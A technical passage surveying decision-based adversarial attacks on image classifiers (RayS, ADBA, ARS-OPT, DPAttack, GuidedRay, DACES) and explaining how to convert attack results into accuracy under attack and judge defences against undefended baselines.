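OPT and Sign-OPT can turn a direction by any amount, and their designers built them to minimise the ℓ2 size. Chen and Gu (2020) designed RayS for the ℓ∞ size. An attacker who changes one pixel value by 8 steps can change all the others by 8 steps without increasing the ℓ∞ size. If the boundary is flat, the best perturbation changes every value by the same amount, and the attacker only has to choose whether each value goes up or down. Earlier experiments had also found that gradient-based attacks with an ℓ∞ limit mostly produce such perturbations. RayS therefore searches only directions made up of +1 and −1, and measures the distance along them as r, the size of the change to each pixel value.

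A CIFAR-10 image has 2^3,072 such directions, far too many to try. RayS starts with +1 everywhere, changes some of the signs, and keeps the new direction if its radius is smaller. The simplest version changes one sign at a time and, with enough queries, reaches a direction that no single sign change can improve. On a flat boundary that direction is the best one overall, but on a curved boundary changing several signs at once may give a better one.

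Changing one sign at a time is slow, so the version that Chen and Gu tested works in blocks. It first changes the sign of all 3,072 values together, then of each half, then of each quarter, and so on. Large blocks can work because neighbouring pixels often need to change in the same direction. Going through every block once, down to blocks of one or two values, takes 4,095 sign changes, so RayS must use very few queries on the changes that don't help.

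It does this with a check much like Sign-OPT's. Before measuring the radius of a new direction, RayS submits the image shifted in that direction by the best radius so far. If the label is unchanged, RayS drops the direction after that single query. Otherwise, it runs a binary search between zero and the best radius to find the new, smaller radius.

With the same two-value image as before, suppose the current direction is (1, −1):

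1. Along (1, −1), the sum 3a + b equals 3r − r = 2r, which reaches 6 at r = 3. The best radius is 3.
2. Changing the second sign gives (1, 1). At r = 3 the sum is 12, so the label is wrong and the direction passes the check. A binary search between 0 and 3 finds the boundary at r = 1.5. To be accurate to 0.001, it needs 12 queries.
3. Changing the first sign then gives (−1, 1). At r = 1.5 the sum is −3, so the label is the original one. RayS rejects the direction after one query and keeps (1, 1).

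The radius of 1.5 is the smallest possible here, because no change of at most 1.5 to each value can raise 3a + b above 6.

The binary search works only if the upper end of its interval always has a wrong label. A midpoint with a wrong label therefore becomes the new upper end, and one with the original label becomes the new lower end. The pseudocode in the RayS paper swaps these two branches. A search that followed it literally in step 2 would converge to a radius of zero, which is the unaltered image. The pseudocode for OPT has the branches in the correct order.

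Chen and Gu write that a direction that fails the check can only have a larger radius. This is true if each ray crosses the boundary only once. But a ray may pass through a thin misclassified region and return to the original class before it reaches the best radius found so far. The check then finds the original label, and RayS discards a direction with a smaller radius. The check therefore saves queries but can miss some smaller perturbations.

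### OPT, Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump and RayS on one undefended network

Chen and Gu compared the four attacks on a small undefended CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 82.5%. They used 1,000 correctly labelled images, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 and at most 10,000 queries per image, and stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded. The published mean query counts leave out failed attacks, so the last column of the table recalculates them with each failure counted as 10,000 queries.

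| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries, successes only | Median queries, successes only | Mean queries, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 31.0% | 2,253 | 1,531 | about 7,600 |
| Sign-OPT | 60.1% | 2,601 | 1,649 | about 5,550 |
| HopSkipJump | 99.7% | 1,022 | 714 | about 1,050 |
| RayS | 99.8% | 793 | 344 | about 810 |

Sign-OPT does better than OPT when failures are included, although the published means make it look slower. OPT's mean covers only the 310 images that were easiest for it, while Sign-OPT's covers 601, including harder ones. Both attacks have low success rates partly because they minimise the ℓ2 size of the perturbation, while success is judged by an ℓ∞ limit.

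The success rates of RayS and HopSkipJump differ by a single image, but RayS needed 22% fewer queries on average, and its median query count was less than half of HopSkipJump's. On undefended ImageNet networks, however, where HopSkipJump often failed, the two success rates are far apart.

### Comparing directions without locating the boundary

RayS still runs a binary search for every direction that passes its check. In 2025, Wang, Zuo and colleagues pointed out in *ADBA* that the attacker only needs to know which of two directions is better, which doesn't require the exact radius of either. Their attack creates two candidate directions by changing the signs of two neighbouring blocks separately, then tests both at the current radius. If neither gets a wrong label, it keeps the old direction. If exactly one does, it adopts that one. If both do, it tries smaller radii until only one does.

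Suppose the candidates are (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the two-value example, and the current radius is 4. At radius 4, both get a wrong label. At radius 2, the sums are 8 and 4, so only (1, 1) gets a wrong label. The attack adopts (1, 1) after four queries and records a radius of 2. The true radius is 1.5, but the attack can leave that refinement to later rounds.

The number of queries depends on which radius the attacker tries. Let p be the probability that a candidate's boundary lies within that radius. If the two candidates are independent, the test separates them with probability 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/2 at p = 1/2. The best choice is therefore the median of the likely boundary distances. On average, the attacker then needs two attempts of two queries each. A version called ADBA-md estimates this median from boundary distances that Wang and colleagues measured beforehand.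 In their tests, it used 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison, compared with about 10 for a binary search in RayS. It needed up to 18% more rounds than the version that tries midpoints, because each round shrinks the radius less, but it used fewer queries overall.

Wang and colleagues attacked six undefended ImageNet networks with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. ADBA-md needed 37% to 58% fewer queries on average than RayS, and both succeeded on nearly every image. With only 1,000 queries, ADBA-md succeeded on about 90% of the images and RayS on about 80%. One comparison is doubtful, because the figures for RayS on DenseNet-161 are identical to those for HopSkipJump on Inception-v3, which suggests a copying error. Leaving it out doesn't change the range of 37% to 58%.

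These savings hold only within one set of tests. On ResNet-50, Wang and colleagues report a mean of 1,244 queries for RayS and 686 for ADBA-md. Chen and Gu had earlier reported 574 for RayS on a ResNet-50 with the same limit and query budget. Comparing ADBA-md with that older figure would suggest that it needs more queries than RayS.

### Looking ahead while turning

Xu and colleagues' attack, ARS-OPT, modifies Sign-OPT to reuse past slope estimates. Sign-OPT estimates the slope at the current direction, takes a step and discards the estimate. ARS-OPT also keeps a second direction that accumulates past estimates, a form of momentum. In each round, it combines the two directions into a "lookahead" direction, estimates the slope there with Sign-OPT's one-query tests, and updates both.

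Xu and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the remaining gap to the smallest distance shrinks like 1/T² for an idealised version of the attack, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex, or roughly bowl-shaped. Strictly speaking, only a constant g satisfies this assumption, because g does not depend on the length of d, and any smooth convex function with that property is constant. The evidence for ARS-OPT is therefore experimental. The table gives the mean ℓ2 distance over 1,000 images for two undefended ImageNet networks of different designs.

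| Network and aim | Sign-OPT, 4,000 queries | ARS-OPT, 4,000 queries | Sign-OPT, 10,000 queries | ARS-OPT, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, untargeted | 23.27 | 24.24 | 8.79 | 9.30 |
| Inception-v4, targeted | 48.33 | 46.60 | 27.53 | 24.02 |
| Swin Transformer, untargeted | 26.41 | 20.04 | 9.90 | 7.21 |
| Swin Transformer, targeted | 35.98 | 26.14 | 25.27 | 12.99 |

In targeted attacks on the Swin Transformer, ARS-OPT got as close to the original image with 6,000 queries as Sign-OPT did with 20,000. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, it saved no queries and ended up slightly worse than Sign-OPT.

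Restricting the search to fewer dimensions helped more consistently, as it had for HopSkipJump. When ARS-OPT drew its random directions from coarse patterns of 56 by 56 pixels, its untargeted distance after 10,000 queries fell from 9.30 to 3.92 on Inception-v4 and from 7.21 to 3.99 on the Swin Transformer. A further version, PARS-OPT, supplements the random directions with gradients computed on surrogate models. With two surrogates, its mean distance on Inception-v4 after 2,000 queries was 9.91, compared with 48.23 for Sign-OPT. However, PARS-OPT requires suitable trained networks in addition to the target's labels.

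### Choosing where to start

RayS and ADBA both start with the direction +1 everywhere, which brightens the whole image. This is a poor direction. On an undefended ResNet-50, Liu and colleagues measured an average starting radius of 0.518 for RayS and 0.354 for ADBA, whereas the usual limit is 0.05. Their own attack, DPAttack, starts at an average of 0.078.

DPAttack computes a starting direction from the image without querying the classifier. It divides the image into small blocks, typically a few pixels wide, and measures how strongly each wave pattern varies from block to block. It then draws random noise in which each pattern is as strong as it is in the image, and keeps only the signs of the resulting changes. Liu and colleagues chose this method because the patterns that vary most in ordinary images were often the ones the networks were most sensitive to. The attack also tries a starting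 direction made from random coloured squares and keeps whichever direction has the closer boundary.

DPAttack's second change is to group values that had the same sign in the starting direction, instead of cutting the image into equal blocks. This avoids some of the missed improvements that occur when all the signs in a block must change together. Suppose the label depends on 3a − 2b, where a and b are neighbouring values, and both signs are +1. The pair contributes 3 − 2 = 1 for each unit of radius. Changing both signs makes this −1, so an attack that treats the pair as one block rejects the change and never tests changing the second sign alone, which would give 5. On ImageNet, DPAttack's grouping leaves between about 6,000 and 20,000 units to search, depending on the block size, instead of 150,528 separate values.

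Liu and colleagues tested the attacks on 200 images with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. The table gives the success rates on the undefended ResNet-50.

| Query budget | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 97.5% | 99.0% | 100.0% |

DPAttack succeeded on more images with 50 queries than ADBA did with 100, but by 3,000 queries the difference is two images out of 200. A better start therefore helps an attacker with few queries much more than one with thousands. DPAttack uses about 15 queries to choose a block size, which is a handicap at the smallest budgets. With a block size fixed in advance, it succeeded on 37% of the images within 10 queries, although Liu and colleagues had picked that size because it worked best across their tests.

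Liu and colleagues also offer an explanation of why changing signs works. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the direction RayS finds comes to resemble the signs of the network's gradient, which the fast gradient sign method uses. An attack can succeed even when many of the signs don't match. In earlier work with a score-based attack, the correct signs for the 20% to 30% of values with the largest gradients were enough to succeed on more than 70% of images.

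The starting direction matters even more in a targeted attack, because most directions never reach the target class. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a direction from the signs of the differences between the original image and a correctly labelled image from the target class. On an undefended ImageNet network, 10.1% of these directions reached the target class at some radius, compared with 0.5% of directions built from images of other classes.

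GuidedRay tests each such direction with one query. It moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, chosen so that the total ℓ2 change equals the distance between the two images. If the classifier returns the target label, a binary search finds the radius and RayS takes over. Otherwise GuidedRay alters the target-class image with noise, rotation, cropping or a change of colour, and tries again. Varied attempts are more likely to include a usable direction. For a CIFAR-10 network, sets of 200 directions contained at least one usable direction 73% of the time when the directions were most similar and 98% of the time when they were most varied.

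On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03, GuidedRay reached a success rate of 20% after 640 queries. RayS, the fastest of the five other attacks to reach that rate, needed 1,329. After 5,000 queries, GuidedRay had succeeded on 81.0% of the images and RayS on 38.9%. Bounce, which estimates the boundary's normal much as HopSkipJump does, came closest to GuidedRay by then, at 69.5%.

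ImageNet was harder to attack. Yuan and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.2, or 51 of the 255 steps, and after 5,000 queries GuidedRay had succeeded on 40.2% of the images, HopSkipJump on 35.5% and RayS on none. GuidedRay needed 641 queries to reach a 20% success rate, and HopSkipJump needed 1,557. When GuidedRay had 30 target-class images to draw on instead of one, its success rate after 5,000 queries rose to 77.4%, so its success depends heavily on how many such images the attacker has collected beforehand.

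### Searching with a population

*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, by Duwe, Münz and Hoos, adapts an evolutionary method to search for small perturbations without following one direction at a time. In each generation, the attack, DACES, draws random perturbations, usually 23, and ranks them by ℓ2 size, with a heavy penalty for those that leave the label unchanged. It then adjusts the distribution it draws from towards the best ones. The first generations centre on the original image, and DACES widens the spread until at least one perturbation changes the label.

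To save queries, DACES at first queries only the smallest perturbation in the population. If that one changes the label, the attack assumes that the larger ones do too. Once the smallest perturbation fails, the population must be close to the boundary, and DACES starts to query about the six smallest. When three quarters of those fail, it queries all 23. This allows 80% more generations with the same number of queries, so a generation uses about 13 queries on average instead of 23. The saving is relative to the same method when it queries the whole population every time, and doesn't show that DACES needs fewer queries than other attacks.

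Duwe and colleagues ran each attack for 30,000 queries per image and scored it by the perturbation sizes it reached along the way, so lower scores are better. Averaged over seven ImageNet networks, the better version of DACES scored 21% below HopSkipJump, which came second. But three of those networks were adversarially trained, and on the four undefended ones the average lead was only 5%. Of these four, DACES was best on the two ResNets, and CGBA, the attack that searches along a semicircle, was best on the other two. In the paper's CIFAR-100 averages, DACES came third, behind CGBA and HopSkipJump, although Duwe and colleagues claim in the abstract that it performed best on average there too.

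DACES has a clearer advantage in running time. It took 25 seconds per ImageNet image on a graphics processor, while CGBA, the next fastest, took 75. It also finds small perturbations for some images on which the other attacks do poorly. When Duwe and colleagues took the best result for each ImageNet image, the average ℓ2 distance was 1.44 with all five attacks and 2.26 without DACES. Relying on a single attack, even one with a good average, can therefore make some images look much harder to attack than they are.

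## From attack results to accuracy under attack

HopSkipJump, RayS and related attacks keep shrinking a perturbation until they run out of queries. For each image, they return an altered version and its distance from the original. To turn these distances into an accuracy figure, a tester sets a perturbation limit and a query budget, then counts the images for which the attack found a misclassified version within both limits.

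### Counting the images within the limit

Suppose a tester attacks a model on ten images. The model mislabels one of them before the attack, so its clean accuracy is 90%. For the other nine, the smallest perturbations found have ℓ∞ sizes of 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10, 12, 15 and 30 steps out of 255. With a limit of 8 steps, the attack succeeds on four of the nine, a success rate of 44.4%. The model still labels five of the ten images correctly, so its accuracy under attack is 50%. In general,

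accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate)

which here is 90% × (1 − 0.444) = 50%. The same run also gives the accuracy at other limits, such as 70% at 4 steps and 10% at 16. Many gradient-based and score-based attacks work inside a fixed limit and only succeed or fail there, so the tester has to run them again for each new limit.

The formula holds only if the success rate is measured only on images that the model first labelled correctly. The survey *Back in Black* defines it this way, and lists three conditions that a paper may impose on a success: a wrong label, a query budget and a perturbation limit. Papers often leave one out. On the same type of ImageNet network, two score-based attacks, Square Attack and ZO-ADMM, have published success rates of 92.2% and 100%. But the ZO-ADMM rate includes wrong labels at any distance, while the Square Attack rate includes only those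 within a limit. The 100% therefore doesn't mean that the network's accuracy is zero at any particular limit.

The formula also fails for other ways of counting. If a tester divides by all ten images above and counts the initial error as a success, the success rate is 50%. The accuracy is then 1 minus that rate, or 50%, and multiplying by the clean accuracy as well would give 45%, which is too low. A targeted success rate can't be converted to accuracy either, because an image given a wrong label other than the target is a failed attack but still an error by the model.

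The choice of images also affects the success rate. Suya and colleagues used 100 ImageNet images that all their target models labelled correctly. This avoids having to decide what counts as success on an image that a model already gets wrong. It also excludes images that at least one model misclassified, so the success rates are probably somewhat lower than they would be on all the images that a given model gets right.

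### One adversarially trained model under six attacks

Chen and Gu tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 87.4%. They used 1,000 random test images, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 and a budget of 40,000 queries per image. The table lists three decision-based attacks, two score-based attacks (Square Attack and SignHunter) and projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD has access to the whole model. It repeatedly steps along the gradient and brings the image back within the limit whenever a step takes it outside. The success rates follow from the formula.

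| Attack | Sees | Accuracy under attack | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | Labels | 85.1% | 2.6% |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 76.8% | 12.1% |
| RayS | Labels | 54.0% | 38.2% |
| Square Attack | Scores | 52.7% | 39.7% |
| SignHunter | Scores | 50.9% | 41.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps | Whole model | 50.6% | 42.1% |

The classifier labels 874 of the 1,000 images correctly before the RayS attack and 540 after it, so the attack succeeds on 334 of 874, or 38.2%. This assumes that the 87.4% clean accuracy was measured on the same 1,000 images. If it was measured on the whole test set, the sample's clean accuracy could differ from it by about two points, nearly as much as the drop under Sign-OPT.

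With 40,000 queries, RayS lowers this model's accuracy by 33.4 points. Sign-OPT lowers it by only 2.3 points with the same access and budget, so the Sign-OPT result alone would understate what such an attacker can do. Sign-OPT is again at a disadvantage under an ℓ∞ limit because it minimises the ℓ2 size.

If RayS finds a wrongly labelled image within the limit, anyone can confirm it with a single query, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such image exists. A model's true robustness at a given limit is the share of images for which it correctly labels the original and every altered version within the limit. Each accuracy in the table is an upper bound on that share for the tested images, and PGD's 50.6% is the tightest of the six.

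Combining attacks can tighten the bound further, because an image is robust only if it survives all of them. Of the 874 images, 540 survived RayS and 506 survived PGD, so between 172 and 506 survived both. The number is probably near the top of that range, since different attacks tend to fail on the same images. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) compared 59 black-box attacks in *BlackboxBench* and found images on which every query-based attack failed or needed a great many queries. Their plots showed that the decision boundaries were far from such images.

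The 54.0% is also an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attacker with 40,000 labels per image. That attacker is weaker than one with access to the whole model, so the model's accuracy against it may be higher than its true robustness. But a better label-only attack could still reduce accuracy below 54.0%.

### What each way of reporting hides

Many attack papers give a median distance instead of an accuracy. In the ten-image example, the median over the nine correctly labelled images is 9 steps, which is above the limit of 8. The attack therefore succeeded on fewer than half of them, but the median doesn't give the exact number. A second model with distances of 1, 1, 1, 1, 9, 9, 9, 9 and 9 has the same median and the same accuracy at 8 steps, but its accuracy is 50% instead of 70% at 4 steps, and zero instead of 20% at 12 steps.

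Chen and Gu propose the average decision boundary distance, which is the average ℓ∞ distance from all test images to the nearest boundary point the attack found. Papers more often average over successful attacks only, which keeps the result below the limit for any model. In Chen and Gu's tests of defended models, the average over successful attacks was very close to the limit of 0.031 for every attack that operated within that limit, so it gave almost no information about the models.

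Averaging over all images has its own problems:

- A single image can dominate the average. If the largest distance in the ten-image example were 120 steps instead of 30, the average over the nine images would rise from 10.3 to 20.3, with no change in accuracy at 8 steps.
- The average can rank models differently from accuracy. Under HopSkipJump, another of Chen and Gu's defended models had a larger average distance than the one in the table (0.064 against 0.060) but a lower accuracy (71.6% against 76.8%).
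- Despite its name, the average depends on the attack. For the model in the table, it was 0.202 with Sign-OPT, 0.060 with HopSkipJump and 0.038 with RayS.

A graph of success rate against perturbation limit shows the success rate at each limit, and the median perturbation is where the curve crosses 50%. But each curve applies to one query budget, and a slow attack may look weak only because it ran out of queries. A graph of success rate against queries shows how fast the attack works at one limit. If that limit is 8 steps, for example, the graph treats an image that the attack brought to 8.1 steps the same as one that it never brought below 100. Neither graph includes clean accuracy, which also affects accuracy under attack. A success rate of 40% reduces a model's accuracy to 57% if it started at 95%, and to 48% if it started at 80%.

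Average query counts can be the most misleading figures, because they usually leave out failed attacks. That is why OPT looked faster than Sign-OPT on CIFAR-10, although it succeeded on only about half as many images. Medians have the same flaw when they leave out failed attacks. On an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, Chen and Gu report a median of 183 queries for HopSkipJump and 296 for RayS, but HopSkipJump succeeded on 19.9% of the images and RayS on 99.8%. Over all 1,000 images, HopSkipJump's median would be above the 10,000-query budget.

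Zheng and colleagues partly correct for this when they compare how hard different networks are to attack. They divide the mean number of queries by the success rate, so failures raise the figure. On the same ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's mean was 750 queries, while Sign-OPT's was 3,104 with a success rate of 36.0%. Dividing gives about 3,770 for HopSkipJump and 8,620 for Sign-OPT. Counting every failure as 10,000 queries reverses the order, with about 8,160 for HopSkipJump and 7,520 for Sign-OPT. The ratio makes HopSkipJump look efficient because it ignores the queries spent on images where the attack failed.

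### How the test settings change the result

Suya and colleagues recommend running an attack until its success rate stops rising. When they ran one surrogate-based attack past the usual 40 steps, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. Researchers often stop such attacks after a fixed number of steps. On Chen and Gu's defended models, RayS's success rate had levelled off after about 10,000 queries, so a budget above 40,000 would probably have changed little. Even so, PGD succeeded on at least 34 images on which RayS had failed. A plateau shows that running the same attack for longer would add little, but another attack might still succeed on more images.

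Very small budgets can also be informative. Square Attack starts with a random pattern, and in tests by Suya and colleagues, this pattern alone changed one undefended ImageNet network's label for about 35% of the images. Easy images like these raise every attack's success rate and make attacks hard to tell apart. Suya and colleagues therefore recommend adding harder tests, such as targeted attacks, smaller perturbation limits and adversarially trained models.

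A budget can limit computing time instead of queries. Suya and colleagues compared RayS with BayesOpt, a decision-based attack that fits a statistical model to past queries to choose the next one. BayesOpt had the higher success rate when queries were few, but RayS did better when both had the same computing time. Which attack gives the lower accuracy therefore depends on whether the attacker is short of queries or computing time.

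The starting point matters most when the budget is small, as the DPAttack results showed. Some attacks also fail to find any wrongly labelled image to start from, and the tester should count these cases as failures. If an attack finds a starting image for 80 of 100 correctly labelled images and succeeds on 40, its success rate is 40%. Leaving out the 20 images with no starting image would raise it to 50%. Trying several starting images and keeping the best result can only lower the accuracy, but the budget should include the queries from every attempt, so ten runs of 1,000 queries count as a 10,000-query attack.

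Stopping early saves queries without changing the accuracy at the chosen limit, as long as the attack stops only once it has succeeded. Chen and Gu did this on undefended networks. But an attack that stops early doesn't reduce the distance further, so the results can't be used to work out the model's accuracy at a smaller limit. A tester who wants distances has to let the attack use its whole query budget.

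### How many images to test

Accuracy on a sample of images differs from accuracy on all the images the sample came from. For an accuracy p measured on n random images, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For RayS's 54.0% on 1,000 images, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points, which gives a range of 50.9% to 57.1%. With 100 images, the margin would be 9.8 points and the range about 44% to 64%. A margin of one point would require about 9,500 images, nearly the whole CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000.

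This margin covers only the choice of images, not the weakness of the attack, which always pushes the measured accuracy up. PGD's 50.6% is just below the range for RayS. Testing RayS on more images would narrow that range but wouldn't bring the measured accuracy closer to the model's true robustness.

To test the effect of sampling, Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, and ran the attacks on each set. Success rates and query counts varied little between sets, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. But results varied widely between images of the same class, so testing a handful of images gives little information about a model.

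### BlackboxBench's standard settings

BlackboxBench fixes many of these choices so that attacks can be compared under the same conditions. Zheng and colleagues ran 13 decision-based and 16 score-based attacks with shared code on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet images. They allowed 10,000 queries for an untargeted attack and 100,000 for a targeted one, because most targeted attacks failed on every image with the smaller budget. Their main ImageNet results used perturbation limits of 0.03 for ℓ∞ and 3 for ℓ2.

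The two limits allow changes of different overall sizes. A change of 0.03 to every value of an ImageNet image has an ℓ2 size of about 11.6, nearly four times the ℓ2 limit. A model may therefore keep more of its accuracy in the ℓ2 test just because the changes were smaller.

Zheng and colleagues calculate success rates only over images that the model labels correctly before the attack, so readers can use the formula to convert these rates to accuracy under attack. The mean and median query counts still leave out failed attacks, so readers need to consider them alongside the success rate.

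The conversion also needs the right clean accuracy. BlackboxBench lists clean accuracies of 60.75% and 62.80% for two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, while a third with the same architecture has 89.69%. The two low figures look like accuracies under attack that were listed as clean accuracies by mistake. At an attack success rate of 20%, a clean accuracy of 60.75% would give 48.6% accuracy under attack, while 89.69% would give 71.8%.

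## What the undefended baseline measures

To find out how much of a model's accuracy under attack comes from its defence, a tester runs the same attack on an undefended baseline and subtracts one accuracy from the other. Mahmood and colleagues write this as

A = D − V

where D is the defended model's accuracy under attack, V is the undefended ("vanilla") model's, and A is the accuracy gain. They describe A as a percent increase, but it is a difference in percentage points. A rise from 5% to 60% is a gain of 55 points, although the accuracy is twelve times as high.

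### How to read a gain

If a defended model has 60% accuracy under attack, its gain over the undefended model is 5 points when the undefended model's accuracy under attack is 55%, and 55 points when it is 5%. The largest possible gain also differs, because the defended model's accuracy under attack can't exceed its clean accuracy. With a clean accuracy of 95%, the largest possible gain is 40 points in the first case and 90 in the second.

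Mahmood and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that takes this into account. The last two columns of the table show the difference between V and 100% and the share of that difference that the required gain would cover.

| V | Gain they ask for | Distance to 100% | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 99% | Zero is acceptable, a loss is not | 1 point | – |
| About 85% | About 10 points | 15 points | 67% |
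| About 40% | At least 25 points | 60 points | 42% |

They justify the 25 points by saying that the attack then fails more than half the time, but a gain of just over 10 points would be enough for that. The rule also requires a defence to prevent a smaller share of the attack's successes when V is 40% than when it is 85%. The thresholds are therefore a matter of judgement.

Mahmood and colleagues found all three levels of V in tests of a single undefended CIFAR-10 network. The attacker trained a surrogate on the original training data and submitted images that fooled the surrogate. V was 98.4% for a targeted Carlini and Wagner attack, 85.3% for the targeted momentum iterative method, and 38.4% for the untargeted version of that method. V therefore depends on the attack as well as the network.

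These scores are not quite accuracies under attack as defined earlier. The network's clean accuracy is 92.78%, yet it scored 99.5% in one untargeted test, which is possible only if that test left out images that the network misclassified before any attack.

### The baseline as a test of the attack

The baseline also shows whether the attack works. Chen and Gu attacked two undefended ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images that each network had labelled correctly. They limited perturbations to an ℓ∞ norm of 0.05 and the decision-based attacks to 10,000 queries per image. The table converts their success rates to accuracies, using the networks' published clean accuracies of 76.2% and 78.0%.

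| Attack | Success rate, ResNet-50 | Implied accuracy | Success rate, Inception-v3 | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 14.2% | 65.4% | 21.9% | 60.9% |
| HopSkipJump | 19.9% | 61.0% | 23.7% | 59.5% |
| Sign-OPT | 36.0% | 48.8% | 39.9% | 46.9% |
| RayS | 99.8% | 0.2% | 98.9% | 0.9% |
| PGD (sees the whole model) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A tester who ran only HopSkipJump would conclude that the undefended ResNet-50 keeps 61% accuracy under attack, but RayS reduces its accuracy to almost zero with the same access and query budget.

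A tester can't tell from a high V why the attack failed. The budget may be too small, the attack may minimise the wrong measure of size, or the code may contain a mistake. A result on one dataset also doesn't carry over to another. HopSkipJump succeeded on 99.7% of images against Chen and Gu's undefended CIFAR-10 network, so a tester who had checked it only there would have trusted it on ImageNet too.

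To find the cause, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate rises. They consider more than 100,000 queries per image normal for attacks without access to the model's internals. They also suggest removing the perturbation limit, after which any working attack should eventually succeed on every image. They regard decision-based attacks as slow but hard for a defence to block by accident, and advise comparing them with gradient-based attacks image by image.

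Sometimes V is high because the test correctly assumes a limited attacker. If a service blocks accounts after 500 queries, the right test allows 500 queries, and an undefended model may do well. The query limit then provides most of the protection, and A measures what the defence adds.

### A difference between two upper bounds

Both D and V are upper bounds on the two models' true robustness. If D\* and V\* are the true values, then

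A = (D\* − V\*) + (D − D\*) − (V − V\*)

The first bracket is the true gain. The second is how much the attack overestimates the defended model's robustness, and the third is how much it overestimates the undefended model's. The second and third cannot be negative, but either can be larger than the other, so A may be too high or too low.

Suppose the true robust accuracy is 50% for the defended model and 0% for the undefended one. If a weak attack leaves them with accuracies of 80% and 75%, the measured gain is 5 points, although the true gain is 50. Now suppose that both true values are 0%, and the attack works on the undefended model but not on the defended one. The measured accuracies might then be 80% for the defended model and 5% for the undefended one, a gain of 75 points for a defence that adds no robustness.

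When V is near zero, V\* must be too, so the third bracket almost disappears and A becomes an upper bound on the true gain. For any V, the true gain can't exceed D, because V\* can't be less than zero. If D is 60% and V is 55%, the true gain could be much larger than 5 points, but not more than 60.

Chen and Gu's CIFAR-10 results show how much the choice of attack can matter. The table compares their small undefended network with the adversarially trained network from the previous section, with success rates again converted to accuracies. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in size and clean accuracy (82.5% and 87.4%), and the decision-based attacks had 10,000 queries per image on the undefended network and 40,000 on the adversarially trained one.

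| Attack | V | D | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 32.9% | 85.1% | 52.2 points |
| HopSkipJump | 0.2% | 76.8% | 76.6 points |
| RayS | 0.2% | 54.0% | 53.8 points |
| PGD | 0% | 50.6% | 50.6 points |

PGD's D of 50.6% means that the true gain is at most 50.6 points, apart from sampling error. HopSkipJump overstates the gain by at least 26 points, even though it defeats the undefended network almost completely. A low V shows only that an attack works on undefended networks. Sign-OPT is much closer to PGD's figure, but only because it overestimates the robustness of both networks. If it also used 40,000 queries on the undefended network, its V would probably fall and its A would rise.

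### Testing the attack on the defended model

An attack can also fail on a defended model because of a simple mistake. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, found one in the published test of a defence whose reported accuracy under attack was 60.15%. The code let some of the network's internal averages change, so the model's behaviour shifted during the attack. When they froze these averages and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the accuracy fell to 1% or less. If the same mistake had not affected an undefended baseline, V would probably have been close to zero, and the defence would have seemed to add about 60 points of accuracy.

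Zimmermann and colleagues propose a test that can expose such failures. It plants adversarial examples in a copy of the defended model and checks whether the attack finds them:

1. The tester keeps every layer of the defended model except the last, which turns the network's internal description of the image into a label.
2. For one test image, the tester makes many randomly altered copies. Some are well within the perturbation limit, and at least one is exactly at the limit.
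3. The tester trains a new last layer with two classes, one for the original image and the copies within the limit, and one for the copies at the limit. If the new layer can't separate them perfectly, the tester skips this image.
4. The copies at the limit are now adversarial examples by construction. The tester runs the original attack on the new model and records whether it finds an adversarial example.

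The tester repeats this for many images and calculates the attack's success rate. Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 95%. They also try about as many random changes as the attack makes queries, because passing the test reveals little about the attack if random search can pass it too.

They applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. The attack with the faulty averages found a planted example for only 4% of images, but it found one for every image after the averages were corrected. Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples, but its designers had tested it with an attack that ignored the detector. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector reduced accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

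Passing the test is necessary but doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough, since two faulty evaluations passed. In one, the attack moved images away from the model's predicted label rather than the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this fault because its two-class model makes no mistakes on the original images. In the other, the test was too easy, with random search succeeding on more than 75% of images.

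Comparing an attack with random changes to the image also works for decision-based attacks, although an attack that uses 10,000 queries has to do clearly better than 10,000 random changes. This comparison complements the undefended baseline, which can't detect when an attack fails only on the defended model.

### What has to match

The gain measures the effect of the defence only if the two models and the two attacks are otherwise alike.

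| What to match | What a mismatch can do |
|---|---|
| Architecture | A larger or deeper network may resist an attack better without any defence |
| Training data and length | More images or longer training can change both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack |
| Preprocessing | If one model's pixel values are divided by 0.25 before the attack, a limit of 0.05 allows a change of only 0.0125 in the original values |
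| Clean accuracy | A less accurate model starts with more errors before the attack begins |
| Test images | One model may get easier images |
| Query budget | Giving the defended model's attacker fewer queries raises D and therefore A |
| Attack tuning | Settings chosen for ordinary networks may work badly on the defended one |

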